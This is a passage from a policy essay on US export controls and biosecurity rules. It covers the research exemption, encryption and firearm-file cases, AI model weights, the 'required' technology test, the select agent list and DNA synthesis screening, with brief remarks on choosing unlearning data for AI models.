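These rules give universities a strong reason to refuse secrecy clauses, which is probably good for science. They also give a researcher who discovers something dangerous an awkward incentive to publish it. The EAR do not apply if she publishes it in full, but if she decides to hold back the method and share it only with a few trusted colleagues abroad, the method becomes subject to the EAR and she may need a licence to send it.

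### The Corson report and Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. His panel reported on 30 September 1982 that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

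The panel did not want to free everything short of classified work. It described a small grey area where limited restrictions might make sense, and set four conditions for putting a technology there:

- the technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
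- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

Under this test, officials would have had to judge each technology's danger and scarcity, but they could have treated a production technique differently from a theory without making either secret.

The government first looked for a way to use the middle category. A White House (1982) order set up a review that was meant to produce a presidential directive on protecting "Sensitive, but Unclassified, Scientific Information". The directive Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189, did nearly the opposite. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive was titled, made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum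 extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to use classification. They had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money, and to review their grants periodically afterwards. A White House (1985) statement explained that efforts to keep technology from adversaries had caused widespread concern about the free exchange of science.

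Classification suits this purpose because it takes effort to impose. An official with authority has to decide to classify the work, justify the decision under written standards and take responsibility for guarding the results. The university learns the terms before it accepts the funding, and many universities would turn down a classified project. An informal request to keep something quiet takes almost no effort, so officials are likely to make too many of them.

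Under the directive, an agency has to choose between full secrecy and no control at all, often before anyone knows what the research will find. Periodic review helps only if the reviewer notices a dangerous result before the scientist publishes it. The directive covers only federally funded research, and officials generally cannot classify privately funded work outside the nuclear field.

The directive's last sentence also has a gap. It forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export-control laws are such statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive, read carefully, left the administration a loophole. In practice, researchers therefore depend on the exemptions in the export regulations at least as much as on the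 directive.

Officials drifted away from the policy, especially after the attacks of September 2001. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that the Defense Department told military agencies in a June 2008 memorandum to stop imposing security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research. Under Secretary Ashton Carter later repeated the instruction in nearly identical terms, and the Federation could find no obvious reason for the repetition. Two officials had to restate a presidential directive, which suggests that contracting officers kept adding restrictions.

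### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The directive and the wording of the research exemption both seem unchanged. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a March 2026 briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the directive "still-current". In the August 2026 text of the EAR, the section on fundamental research dates from 2016, and the section on published information was last amended in April 2024.

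The pressure has come through research funding instead. The Association of American Universities notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 continued a ban on some Pentagon funding for researchers who receive support from listed foreign institutions. A bill introduced in September 2025 would go further and deny federal money for fundamental research done with a broad class of Chinese universities. According to Mayer Brown, Congress rejected a proposal to make universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, lists planned measures that include a ban on fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities" and automated vetting of proposals.

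Most of these measures restrict who takes part in research, but not its results. They could still narrow the exemption, even if its wording stays the same. If more awards carry conditions on foreign participation or on sharing results, fewer projects will meet the definition of fundamental research, particularly under the ITAR.

### Encryption source code

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Until 1996 the United States kept most encryption software on its munitions list. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, together with its source code, the version that people write and read. The State Department told him that he needed a licence. The exemption for public information did not help, because it covers only information about defence articles, and the department treated the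 program itself as a defence article.

Bernstein sued. Mark and Scher quote his complaint that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", present it at conferences or publish it. A district court agreed in 1996 that the licensing rules restrained his speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him. The panel's decision covered source code but not object code, the translated version that a computer runs, which communicates little to a human reader. The decision is not binding because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then relaxed the rules.

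Officials told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. He sued and lost in the trial court. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules.

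The government had loosened its position in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the EAR, but denied encryption software the usual exemption for published material. In January 2000 it let people post public source code without waiting for a licence if they told officials where to find it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a printed book of encryption source code is still outside the EAR, while the electronic form is subject to them. The *Published* section of the Code of Federal Regulations now exempts published encryption software only if it meets extra conditions.

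Officials sensibly treated electronic code differently from printed code, since a computer can run it at once, but the difference mattered little in practice. In the 1990s, volunteers in Europe scanned printed books of source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software from the pages. Programmers outside the United States could also write their own encryption, and American companies needed encryption to sell things online. The control may have slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but it did not keep the knowledge in the country.

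### Firearm files

In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printable pistol. The State Department told it to remove them, and the group sued. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states blocked it in court.

The files became harder to control when the government decided to move many civilian firearms from the ITAR to the EAR, because under the ordinary EAR rule anyone could have ended the controls on the files by posting them. The Commerce Department therefore added an exception to the definition of published information in its January 2020 rule, and stressed that the move "does not deregulate the transferred items". A court order kept the files under the ITAR for another year. The Commerce rules took over on 26 May 2021, when an appeals court's decision took effect (Federal Register, 2021). A 2025 Commerce Department rule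 revised other firearms controls, but the exception was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

The exception applies to software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, if somebody posts it online in an electronic format that a machine can use as is. A gunsmithing manual for the same weapon remains exempt. The boundary depends on how much skill the reader needs, and using a file that drives a printer takes much less skill than following a book. That difference is a better reason for control than electronic format alone. However, the text does not specify how much conversion a file must need before it stops being "ready" for a machine, so someone could try to escape the exception by posting a file that needs one more conversion step.

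Copies of the 2013 files had already spread widely by then, and an American rule has little effect on foreign websites. The exception may still discourage American sites from hosting new files. It also shows that regulators can keep controlling public information when they think it is dangerous enough, although they have done so for only a few kinds of file.

### AI model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. It added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest models then in development. The entry did not cover published weights. The department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the moment.

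A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to a single company in many foreign countries, but not to publish them on a website. This made some sense because the most capable models were mostly closed, so a rule for closed weights covered the models that worried officials most. It also avoided a dispute over whether publishing weights is speech. But the approach depended on developers continuing to keep their best models private, and it gave officials no way to stop a developer that decided to publish one.

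The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it and confirms that the government had never enforced it, so the rule was never really tested. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists among the interim rule's effects the removal of entry 4E091 and the removal of a related provision that extended the control to some models produced abroad.

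The new rule mainly restricts access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule returns to controlling materials instead of information. The control list now has no entry specific to model weights. Unpublished weights probably still fall under the EAR's general restrictions on certain destinations, users and purposes, and published weights are exempt, like other published technology.

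### Publication without a test of danger

The main objection to these exemptions is that publishing controlled information releases it from control without anyone having to assess how dangerous it is. Under the EAR, a company that needs a licence to email a technical drawing to one foreign engineer can remove the requirement by publishing the drawing. Companies usually don't, because they want to keep valuable technology secret, but academic scientists build their careers on publishing. The objection is therefore strongest when a dangerous result comes from a university, costs little to use and has no commercial owner.

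Defenders of the exemption reply that controlling public information is futile and harms science. The futility argument is convincing for a paper that has been in libraries for years, but much less so for a manuscript that has been submitted to a journal and not yet published, which the EAR also exempt. Restricting that manuscript could still work, at least until somebody else made the same discovery.

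For unpublished research, the defence of the exemption has to rest on the harm that controls would do to science. Researchers would need permission to talk to foreign colleagues, universities would have to check the nationality of everyone in a laboratory, and officials would have to assess huge numbers of results, nearly all of them harmless. The Corson panel's finding supports this defence, because it suggests that such controls would have stopped few of the transfers that helped the Soviet Union. But that finding concerned a large state that wanted military technology and had spies and front companies to get it. A small group that wanted to misuse biology might rely on open papers much more. Even the 1985 directive warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as universities worked more closely with industry and government.

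The exemption seems right as a default, because most research is harmless and a general licensing system would be very expensive. It is a poor rule for the few results that could do great harm, but the firearm exception suggests that regulators can exclude a narrow category and keep the exemption for everything else.

Developers cannot use publication status in the same way to decide what an AI model should unlearn. Models learn largely from public text, so exempting public information would leave the forget set almost empty. The argument that restricting published information is futile is also weaker here, because unlearning a published method is meant to stop the model from finding it for users, explaining it and correcting their mistakes. That help may be scarce even when the paper is widely available.

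The idea behind the firearm exception is more useful, because it separates an explanation from something a person can use without understanding it. A developer could put ready-to-use files and complete protocols in the forget set and keep textbooks in the retain set. However, a capable model can turn an explanation into working instructions, much as the volunteers turned printed pages back into software. The developer would have to test what the model can produce from the retained material, since sorting documents by format would not reveal that.

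## "Required" technology: controlling only what makes the difference

Most of the knowledge that goes into a controlled product also goes into ordinary ones. Making military radar takes much the same soldering, circuit theory and quality checks as making radios. Export law therefore controls only "required" technology, the knowledge that gets a product over a stated limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "required" technology as the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Wassenaar control lists use the same definition. "Technology" here means information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item, and it can take any form, including a drawing, a formula or a conversation.

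The definition works through the General Technology Note, a short rule near the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). Most entries on the list describe goods. The note extends control to the technology required for developing, producing or using those goods, on terms that each category of the list sets out. An exporter with a technical document therefore has to ask roughly four questions:

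1. Does the document concern a product on the list, and what performance or function puts the product there?
2. Is the information necessary for developing, producing or using that product?
3. Is it peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed performance or function?
4. Does an exemption apply?

The European Union's version of the note, which EU Monitor reproduces, exempts public information, basic scientific research and the minimum that a patent application needs. With a few exceptions, it also exempts the minimum that a customer needs to install, operate, check and repair goods that are uncontrolled or that a government has already approved for export. A factory that lawfully buys a controlled machine can get the manual, but the seller can't include instructions for building another one.

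### The 400 MHz example

The American regulations illustrate the definition with an imaginary product X, which is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production technologies A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz at most. Adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz or more, so D and E are required technology, and A, B and C are not.

The law controls only what a manufacturer who can already make the best uncontrolled version would have to add to make the fast one. The fast version presumably also needs A, B and C, but controlling everything necessary for it would mean controlling all five, along with a great deal of ordinary engineering.

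Now suppose that a hearing-aid company also uses D, and that hearing aids are not controlled. D still counts as "required", because under the definition required technology "may be shared by different products". Under the General Technology Note, it stays controlled even when it applies to uncontrolled goods, so the company may need a licence to send D to its own factory abroad. The American rules are more lenient about physical parts. A part is generally not controlled as "specially designed" if it matches one already in production for an ordinary uncontrolled product.

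The test doesn't depend on how many people know something. If C is indispensable but widely known, it stays uncontrolled only because makers of the 399 MHz version already use it. If D were common knowledge among engineers but nobody had published it, D would still be controlled, because the exemption depends on publication.

The test can fail badly if C is the difficult part, because it assumes that everybody can already reach 399 MHz. If only one firm has mastered C, while D and E are in every textbook, then D and E are exempt because they are public, and C is exempt because it reaches only 399 MHz. A country that lacked only C could then buy it without a licence under this entry.

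The "required" test also becomes much less selective when an entry sets no numerical threshold. The regulations give the example of aircraft specially designed "for military use". Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft military counts as required, "regardless of significance", so the technology for a trivial fitting can qualify as well as a major advance.

### The Bucy report

The idea of controlling the decisive knowledge goes back at least to *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. The task force's four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics.

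American officials were then receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, about a tenth of them for exports to Communist countries. The task force thought they spent too much time on sales of finished products and too little on deals in which a company taught the buyer to make the product. It wanted them to release most commercial products and concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things".

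It mainly argued that know-how lets a buyer make more of a product and then improve it, while buying the product provides only what that product can do. The subcommittees found that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently designed and manufactured it. A seller also couldn't attach useful conditions to know-how, because nobody can take back a skill once someone has learned it. With a computer, the buyer might promise to use it only for civilian work, and an inspector might occasionally check.

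The four subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Building a complete factory for the buyer came first, closely followed by licences with extensive teaching. Engineering documents ranked lower, and trade exhibits came last. Most of the effective methods put experienced people in regular contact with learners, which fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi later argued about tacit knowledge. The task force admitted that its ranking was "obviously arbitrary", though the subcommittees agreed closely.

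The report's closest equivalent to "required" technology is keystone equipment, the machine that completes a production line. If only one machine on the line is unique and the rest are general-purpose, officials should worry about the unique one. The later definition of "required" covers technologies D and E for the same reason.

Many of the report's contributors worked for companies that stood to gain from freer product sales, including Boeing, General Electric and Intel. That is a reason for some suspicion, but the report also recommended tight control of joint ventures and teaching licences. Some companies in these industries were already selling these, so the advice would have lost the industry some business too.

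The task force also expected any technological lead to be short-lived. When two countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the gap between them would gradually close whatever officials did. Controls made most sense for a sudden advance that few people yet understood. This implies that officials should regularly remove old items from a control list, but doing so proved difficult.

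### The list of militarily critical technologies

Congress adopted much of this thinking in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. According to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, the department had to consider know-how, keystone equipment, and goods that came with sophisticated operating knowledge. These categories are nearly the same as the Bucy report's. The first list appeared in 1980. It was meant to inform the Commerce Department's control list and did not itself restrict exports.

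The Bucy report had called for short lists, but this list kept growing. A 1980s article, *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, described it as an "ever-growing list of virtually every high technology known". By 2013 it had more than 500 data sheets in 20 sections. The Commerce Department complained as early as 1982 that the list was not specific enough for licensing decisions, and was still complaining three decades later. Commerce officials also thought that a more useful version might have to be partly classified, a difficulty nuclear officials also have with precise guidance.

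In 2008 the Defense Department ordered that every section of the list be updated at least every two years, but it stopped updating the list in 2011 and cut the programme's budget from $4 million to about $1.5 million. This hardly affected licensing officials, because the department's export-control office had about 50 engineers and a network of outside specialists, whose knowledge of fast-moving fields went beyond what any printed list contained. An official from the list's programme objected that informal advice leaves no record for later analysis and may not produce consistent answers. The objection is fair, but consistent answers based on an obsolete list are not much better.

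The DoD Office of Inspector General (2016) called the list "ineffective". The department had asked in 2015 to be released from its legal duty to maintain the list, but the request failed. At the time of the Inspector General's report, it was cancelling its instruction on the list and directing staff to the ordinary export-control lists. In January 2021, GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* reported that the department had begun compiling a new list of critical technologies but had not yet decided how to share it with other agencies.

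The failure is weak evidence against controlling decisive knowledge, which the Commerce list still does through the word "required". But it suggests that naming important technologies is the easy part. Someone also has to state how good a technology must be before it matters, and keep paying experts to revise that threshold.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members applied the "required" test to computer security because they were worried about governments buying spyware to watch particular people. They defined "intrusion software" as, roughly, software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs programs. They controlled systems and software specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology required to develop it.

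This entry had no threshold like 400 MHz. A program either performed the listed function or it didn't, and people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge as people who attack them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often has to show that an attacker could use it and then explain it to whoever can repair the program, perhaps in another country, and that explanation may contain the very knowledge an attacker lacks.

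The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The proposed rule counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology and also covered products that companies use to test network security. The bureau asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

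Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* reports that officials had at first identified only a handful of technologies that the spyware control would catch. Security researchers expected it to catch far more. Bratus (2015), an academic at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the wording was "overbroad, vague" and would directly affect his own work. Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad* quotes Cisco, which argued that nobody could expect all the people and tools needed to secure a complex network to be in one country. The exemption for published information helped little, because careful researchers keep a flaw private until it is fixed.

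Randy Wheeler, an official at the bureau, tried to clarify the distinction in a conference call that Threatpost reported. She said that finding, studying and testing a vulnerability would not be controlled, but developing or testing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, would be. This was hard to reconcile with the proposal's wording on proprietary research. It also separated parts of the same work, since researchers often write an exploit to check that a flaw is serious.

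Part of the problem was specific to the American proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital-rights group, pointed out that Britain's version of the control did not affect the reporting of vulnerabilities, and argued that the American proposal disregarded the protections in Wassenaar's General Notes. The international text therefore allowed a narrower reading, but researchers who work across borders would have had to rely on every government choosing it.

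The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in late July 2015, as eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reports. It then renegotiated the control with the other Wassenaar members, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items* (2021). The 2017 changes exempted technology exchanged to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to a security incident.

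The United States adopted the revised control in an October 2021 rule, along with a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). The rule took effect on 7 March 2022 (International Trade Insights, 2022), more than eight years after the members had agreed on the original control.

The 2017 exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. A description of a software flaw is exempt when a researcher sends it to the people who will fix the program, but the same description may be controlled when she sells it to a spyware company. The "required" test could not separate these cases, because the description is just as useful for an attack in both.

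### Setting the limit and keeping it current

The "required" test works best when a measurable limit separates the products that worry officials from the rest. It then leaves most engineering knowledge uncontrolled, which a rule based on subject cannot do, and it can cover unpublished knowledge without anybody having to declare it secret. Of the tests discussed so far, it comes closest to measuring how much a piece of knowledge adds to a danger.

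Applying the "required" test takes considerable expertise. The example with five technologies is easy because the regulations state what each combination can achieve, but real know-how rarely divides into separate technologies with known effects. A visiting engineer might make small improvements to every stage of production that together raise the speed from 399 to 401 MHz. It is then unclear whether all of her advice is required technology or none of it.

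The limit is also only a proxy for danger. A product that runs at 399 MHz is almost as useful to an army as one that runs at 400 MHz. Regulators accept this imprecision because exporters can apply a fixed limit without asking them.

Performance limits for computers go out of date quickly. In January 2002 the US government raised the threshold above which computers needed an export licence for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second. Under the old threshold, licensing officers would have spent more and more of their time on machines that were becoming ordinary. The current US definition of a supercomputer requires at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. As chips improve, more machines will meet that definition unless officials change it.

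Raising a limit can also free technology from control. If X became controlled only at 500 MHz, and D and E could reach no more than 450, both would immediately stop being required technology. Nobody would have to review any documents, whereas nuclear officials had to review hundreds of thousands. Lowering the limit again would bring D and E back under control, but only for people who had not already received them.

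International revision is slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) appeared 14 months after the members met. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that in November 2025 the European Union was working from a Wassenaar list of December 2024. That update changed individual entries but not the General Notes, so governments evidently find the limits harder to keep right than the "required" test. AI developers who want to judge documents by what they add to a dangerous ability would also have to choose and revise a limit, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

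## Agent lists and definitions by function

Biologists have no measurable limit like 400 MHz to separate a dangerous microbe from an ordinary one, so American regulators started with a list of names. A laboratory must register with the government to keep a listed organism, but generally not to keep an unlisted one. The alternative is control by function, which covers an organism or a piece of DNA because of what it can do, regardless of its name. Officials have moved parts of the system toward control by function, but they still rely heavily on lists.

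### The select agent list

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because he had misled the supplier, but no law stopped a private citizen from owning the bacteria. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The rules did not cover a laboratory that already had a listed agent and never shipped it. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, Congress extended control to possession and use in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which also gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) authority over threats to crops and livestock.

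The two departments run the programme together. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) says in a fact sheet that it covers agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals, plants, or animal and plant products. Its examples include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. Laboratories that hold listed agents must keep inventories, accept inspections and admit only people whom the FBI has checked. They also need approval before sending an agent to anyone else.

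The programme controls who has the organisms but puts almost no limits on knowledge about them. An unregistered biologist can read, teach and publish about anthrax, and can download the genomes of many listed agents from public databases. This approach makes sense as long as people with the knowledge cannot easily make the organisms.

When HHS decides whether to list an agent, the 2002 Act requires it to consider how badly the agent affects human health, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. These criteria mostly concern what an agent does, so the list records judgements about function. Experts make each judgement once, and a laboratory manager then only has to look up the agent's name.

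The Act also requires a review of the list every two years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* summarises the latest revision, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and removed five agents. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, and scientists had complained that the listing hampered vaccine research. The other two were a horse virus and a crop pathogen. The revision left a little over 60 agents and toxins on the list.

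Reviews can take much longer than two years. The docket number on HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) dates from 2020, almost five years before the changes took effect. USDA explained in its own Federal Register rule (2024) that it had begun the review within two years of completing the previous one. The law may permit this, but a list revised this slowly will often lag behind the science.

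For years the rules treated all listed agents much the same. HHS officials asked whether to divide the list into tiers in a request for public comment, *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002*, citing National Research Council advice to order agents by their potential as biological threats. A presidential order of July 2010 called for tiers, and rules issued in 2012 created Tier 1 for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and of mass casualties or severe economic damage. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess whether staff are trustworthy before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The latest revision moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024).

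### Where names fail

Suppose a country bans imports of the Harbour biscuit by name. Customs officers would seize a stale Harbour biscuit but let through a copy made to the same recipe under another brand. If the country instead bans "any biscuit that stays crisp for ten years", the ban covers the copy and not the stale biscuit. But an officer can't tell whether a fresh biscuit is banned without waiting ten years or trusting somebody's prediction.

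The select agent rules face similar cases, and officials have patched the list to deal with them.

| Case | Problem with the name | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed organism | Scientists reclassify it, so its name no longer matches the list | Officials update the list and give older names where needed |
| Hybrid of two organisms | Only one parent may be on the list | The rules cover genetically modified listed agents, and officials can list a hybrid separately |
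| Organism made from synthetic DNA | Nobody obtained a sample from a registered laboratory | The rules cover a synthetic copy as well as a natural one |
| Fragment of a listed genome | Most fragments are harmless alone, but some are not | The rules cover genetic material only if it can do certain things |
| Harmless strain of a listed species | It has the same name as the dangerous strains | Officials can exclude a weakened strain |

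The provisions on genetic elements add a test of function to the list. They cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genetic material that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or laboratory system can produce the toxin from it. They do not cover a fragment that can do neither, even if it comes from a listed organism. They also do not cover a genome sequence in a computer file, because they apply to the physical molecule.

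The exclusions instead remove some strains from control. A scientist who has a weakened strain, such as one used in a vaccine, can submit evidence that it poses no severe threat. If officials agree, other laboratories can use the strain without registering. The exclusion ends for anyone who restores or increases the strain's ability to cause disease. This arrangement is sensible, but officials have to study each strain separately, and a harmless strain stays under control if nobody applies to exclude it.

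Regulators have sometimes had to list hybrid viruses separately. In 2021 HHS added an entry for certain laboratory hybrids of the SARS virus, which was already listed, and the unlisted virus that causes Covid-19. The entry settled the status of those hybrids, but similar combinations of other viruses may raise the same question.

Congress took a different approach to smallpox in 2004, when it made unauthorised possession of the virus a serious crime and defined the virus to include any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Scientists worried that this definition might also cover related viruses, including the one in smallpox vaccine. In 2008 Justice Department lawyers interpreted the law narrowly to exclude these natural relatives. The threshold measures only genetic similarity, and a very similar virus can still be much less dangerous.

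### The 2010 study of prediction from sequence

Synthetic DNA made these weaknesses more serious. Companies can make DNA from a sequence that a customer sends them, so a person might obtain a listed virus without a laboratory sample. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, warned that this technology was rapidly making pathogens easier to acquire. The National Institutes of Health then asked the National Research Council what scientific advances would be needed to replace the list with a system that predicted from a DNA sequence whether the resulting organism should be a select agent.

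The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that an accurate system of this kind was not feasible. One reason is that select agent status isn't purely biological. It depends partly on whether a vaccine or treatment exists, which can't be determined from a genome. A good new vaccine could weaken the case for listing a virus even if the virus itself hadn't changed.

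The biology is also hard to predict. Whether a microbe causes disease, spreads easily or survives outside a host depends on many genes acting together, and on the host and the surroundings. A small genetic change may have a large effect or none. Researchers would normally check a prediction by making the organism and testing it, but the rules are supposed to prevent them from doing this with a suspected pathogen unless they have safeguards. A regulator also needs much more certainty than a scientist choosing the next experiment, because a wrong prediction could expose somebody to prosecution or leave a dangerous organism unregulated.

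The committee made two less ambitious proposals. The first was to keep the list but define each agent on it by genetic sequence. Experts would specify which genes an organism needs to count as a particular agent, and software would compare each gene in a new sequence with known versions from that agent and its relatives. This would give each agent a clearer boundary, the "brighter line" of the report's subtitle, and would help with hybrids and synthetic copies. It would not detect unlisted dangers, because the software would classify sequences without predicting their effects.

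The second proposal was a "yellow flag" system for sequences of concern, which give some reason for caution even if they don't amount to a select agent. A match would prompt somebody to look into the order but wouldn't make it illegal. The two proposals complement each other because the legal duty would depend on something a laboratory can determine, while the less certain evidence about function would only prompt questions about the order.

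The committee's finding about whole organisms still seems sound, and no American rule adopted since has replaced the select agent list with prediction. But scientists have become better at recognising the likely function of a single gene or protein, especially one that resembles something already studied. Identifying a known toxin gene in a DNA order is much easier than predicting whether an unfamiliar virus would cause an epidemic.

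Artificial intelligence has made resemblance less reliable, however. Gammack, writing from the position of a company that makes synthetic DNA, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins works when a threat looks familiar, but less well when AI has redesigned a sequence and kept its function. Researchers found in 2025 that some screening software missed AI-redesigned proteins, although updates caught most of them. Gammack has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind his less careful competitors, but he is describing a real limit of any system based on resemblance. This limit gives regulators a stronger reason to want a test of function, but function is still not much easier to predict.

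### From closest match to sequences of concern

The dispute over whether to list agents by name or define them by function has had its largest practical effect on companies that sell synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American concern to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. In the mid-2000s, before the government issued any guidance, private groups developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

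HHS published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in November 2009 and the final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and asked companies to check their customers as well as the DNA. It covered double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

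The guidance used a "best match" test, in which a company compares the ordered sequence with a large database of known sequences to find the closest match. The company investigates the order if the match comes from a select agent and normally lets it pass if the match comes from a harmless relative. Related organisms share many genes, so flagging every resemblance to a listed agent would produce a huge number of false alarms. Looking for the closest match reduces them, and it doesn't require officials to choose a percentage like the one in the smallpox law.

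But the test depends on the list, so it misses harmful genes from unlisted organisms. Scientists raised this problem while HHS was preparing the guidance. According to Pandemic Information News (2010), HHS answered that too little was known about sequences from other microbes to say which ones should make a company suspicious. That answer was reasonable for 2010 and fits the National Research Council's finding from the same year, but it left companies with no instructions about a known gap.

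HHS replaced the guidance in October 2023. According to the *synthetic nucleic acid screening* page of ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, the new version also set standards for makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The 2023 guidance used the term "sequences of concern" and called for companies to eventually apply it to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unlisted organisms.

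The White House made much of this a funding condition in April 2024. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the rules. The framework postponed the harder test until 13 October 2026. Until then, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, a sequence counted as a concern if its best match was to a select agent or, for international orders, to an agent on the US export-control list. It did not count if an unregulated organism had an identical sequence.

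The framework also let companies clear an order based on a sequence's function. Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes "exempted sequences", which meet the definition of a sequence of concern but have no known role in disease or toxicity. A company could recognise these and still comply. Functional evidence is easier to use for this when scientists already understand a gene well, because many genes in a dangerous organism do the same routine work as their counterparts in harmless ones.

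The test of function was never properly tried. In May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace the framework, but the October 2026 deadline remained. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that companies would soon have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did. The guidance on how to do this had still not appeared. About three weeks after the deadline, the White House replaced the whole framework.

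### The November 2026 policy

The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, still applies only to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, lists what those suppliers must do: check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with approved software, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

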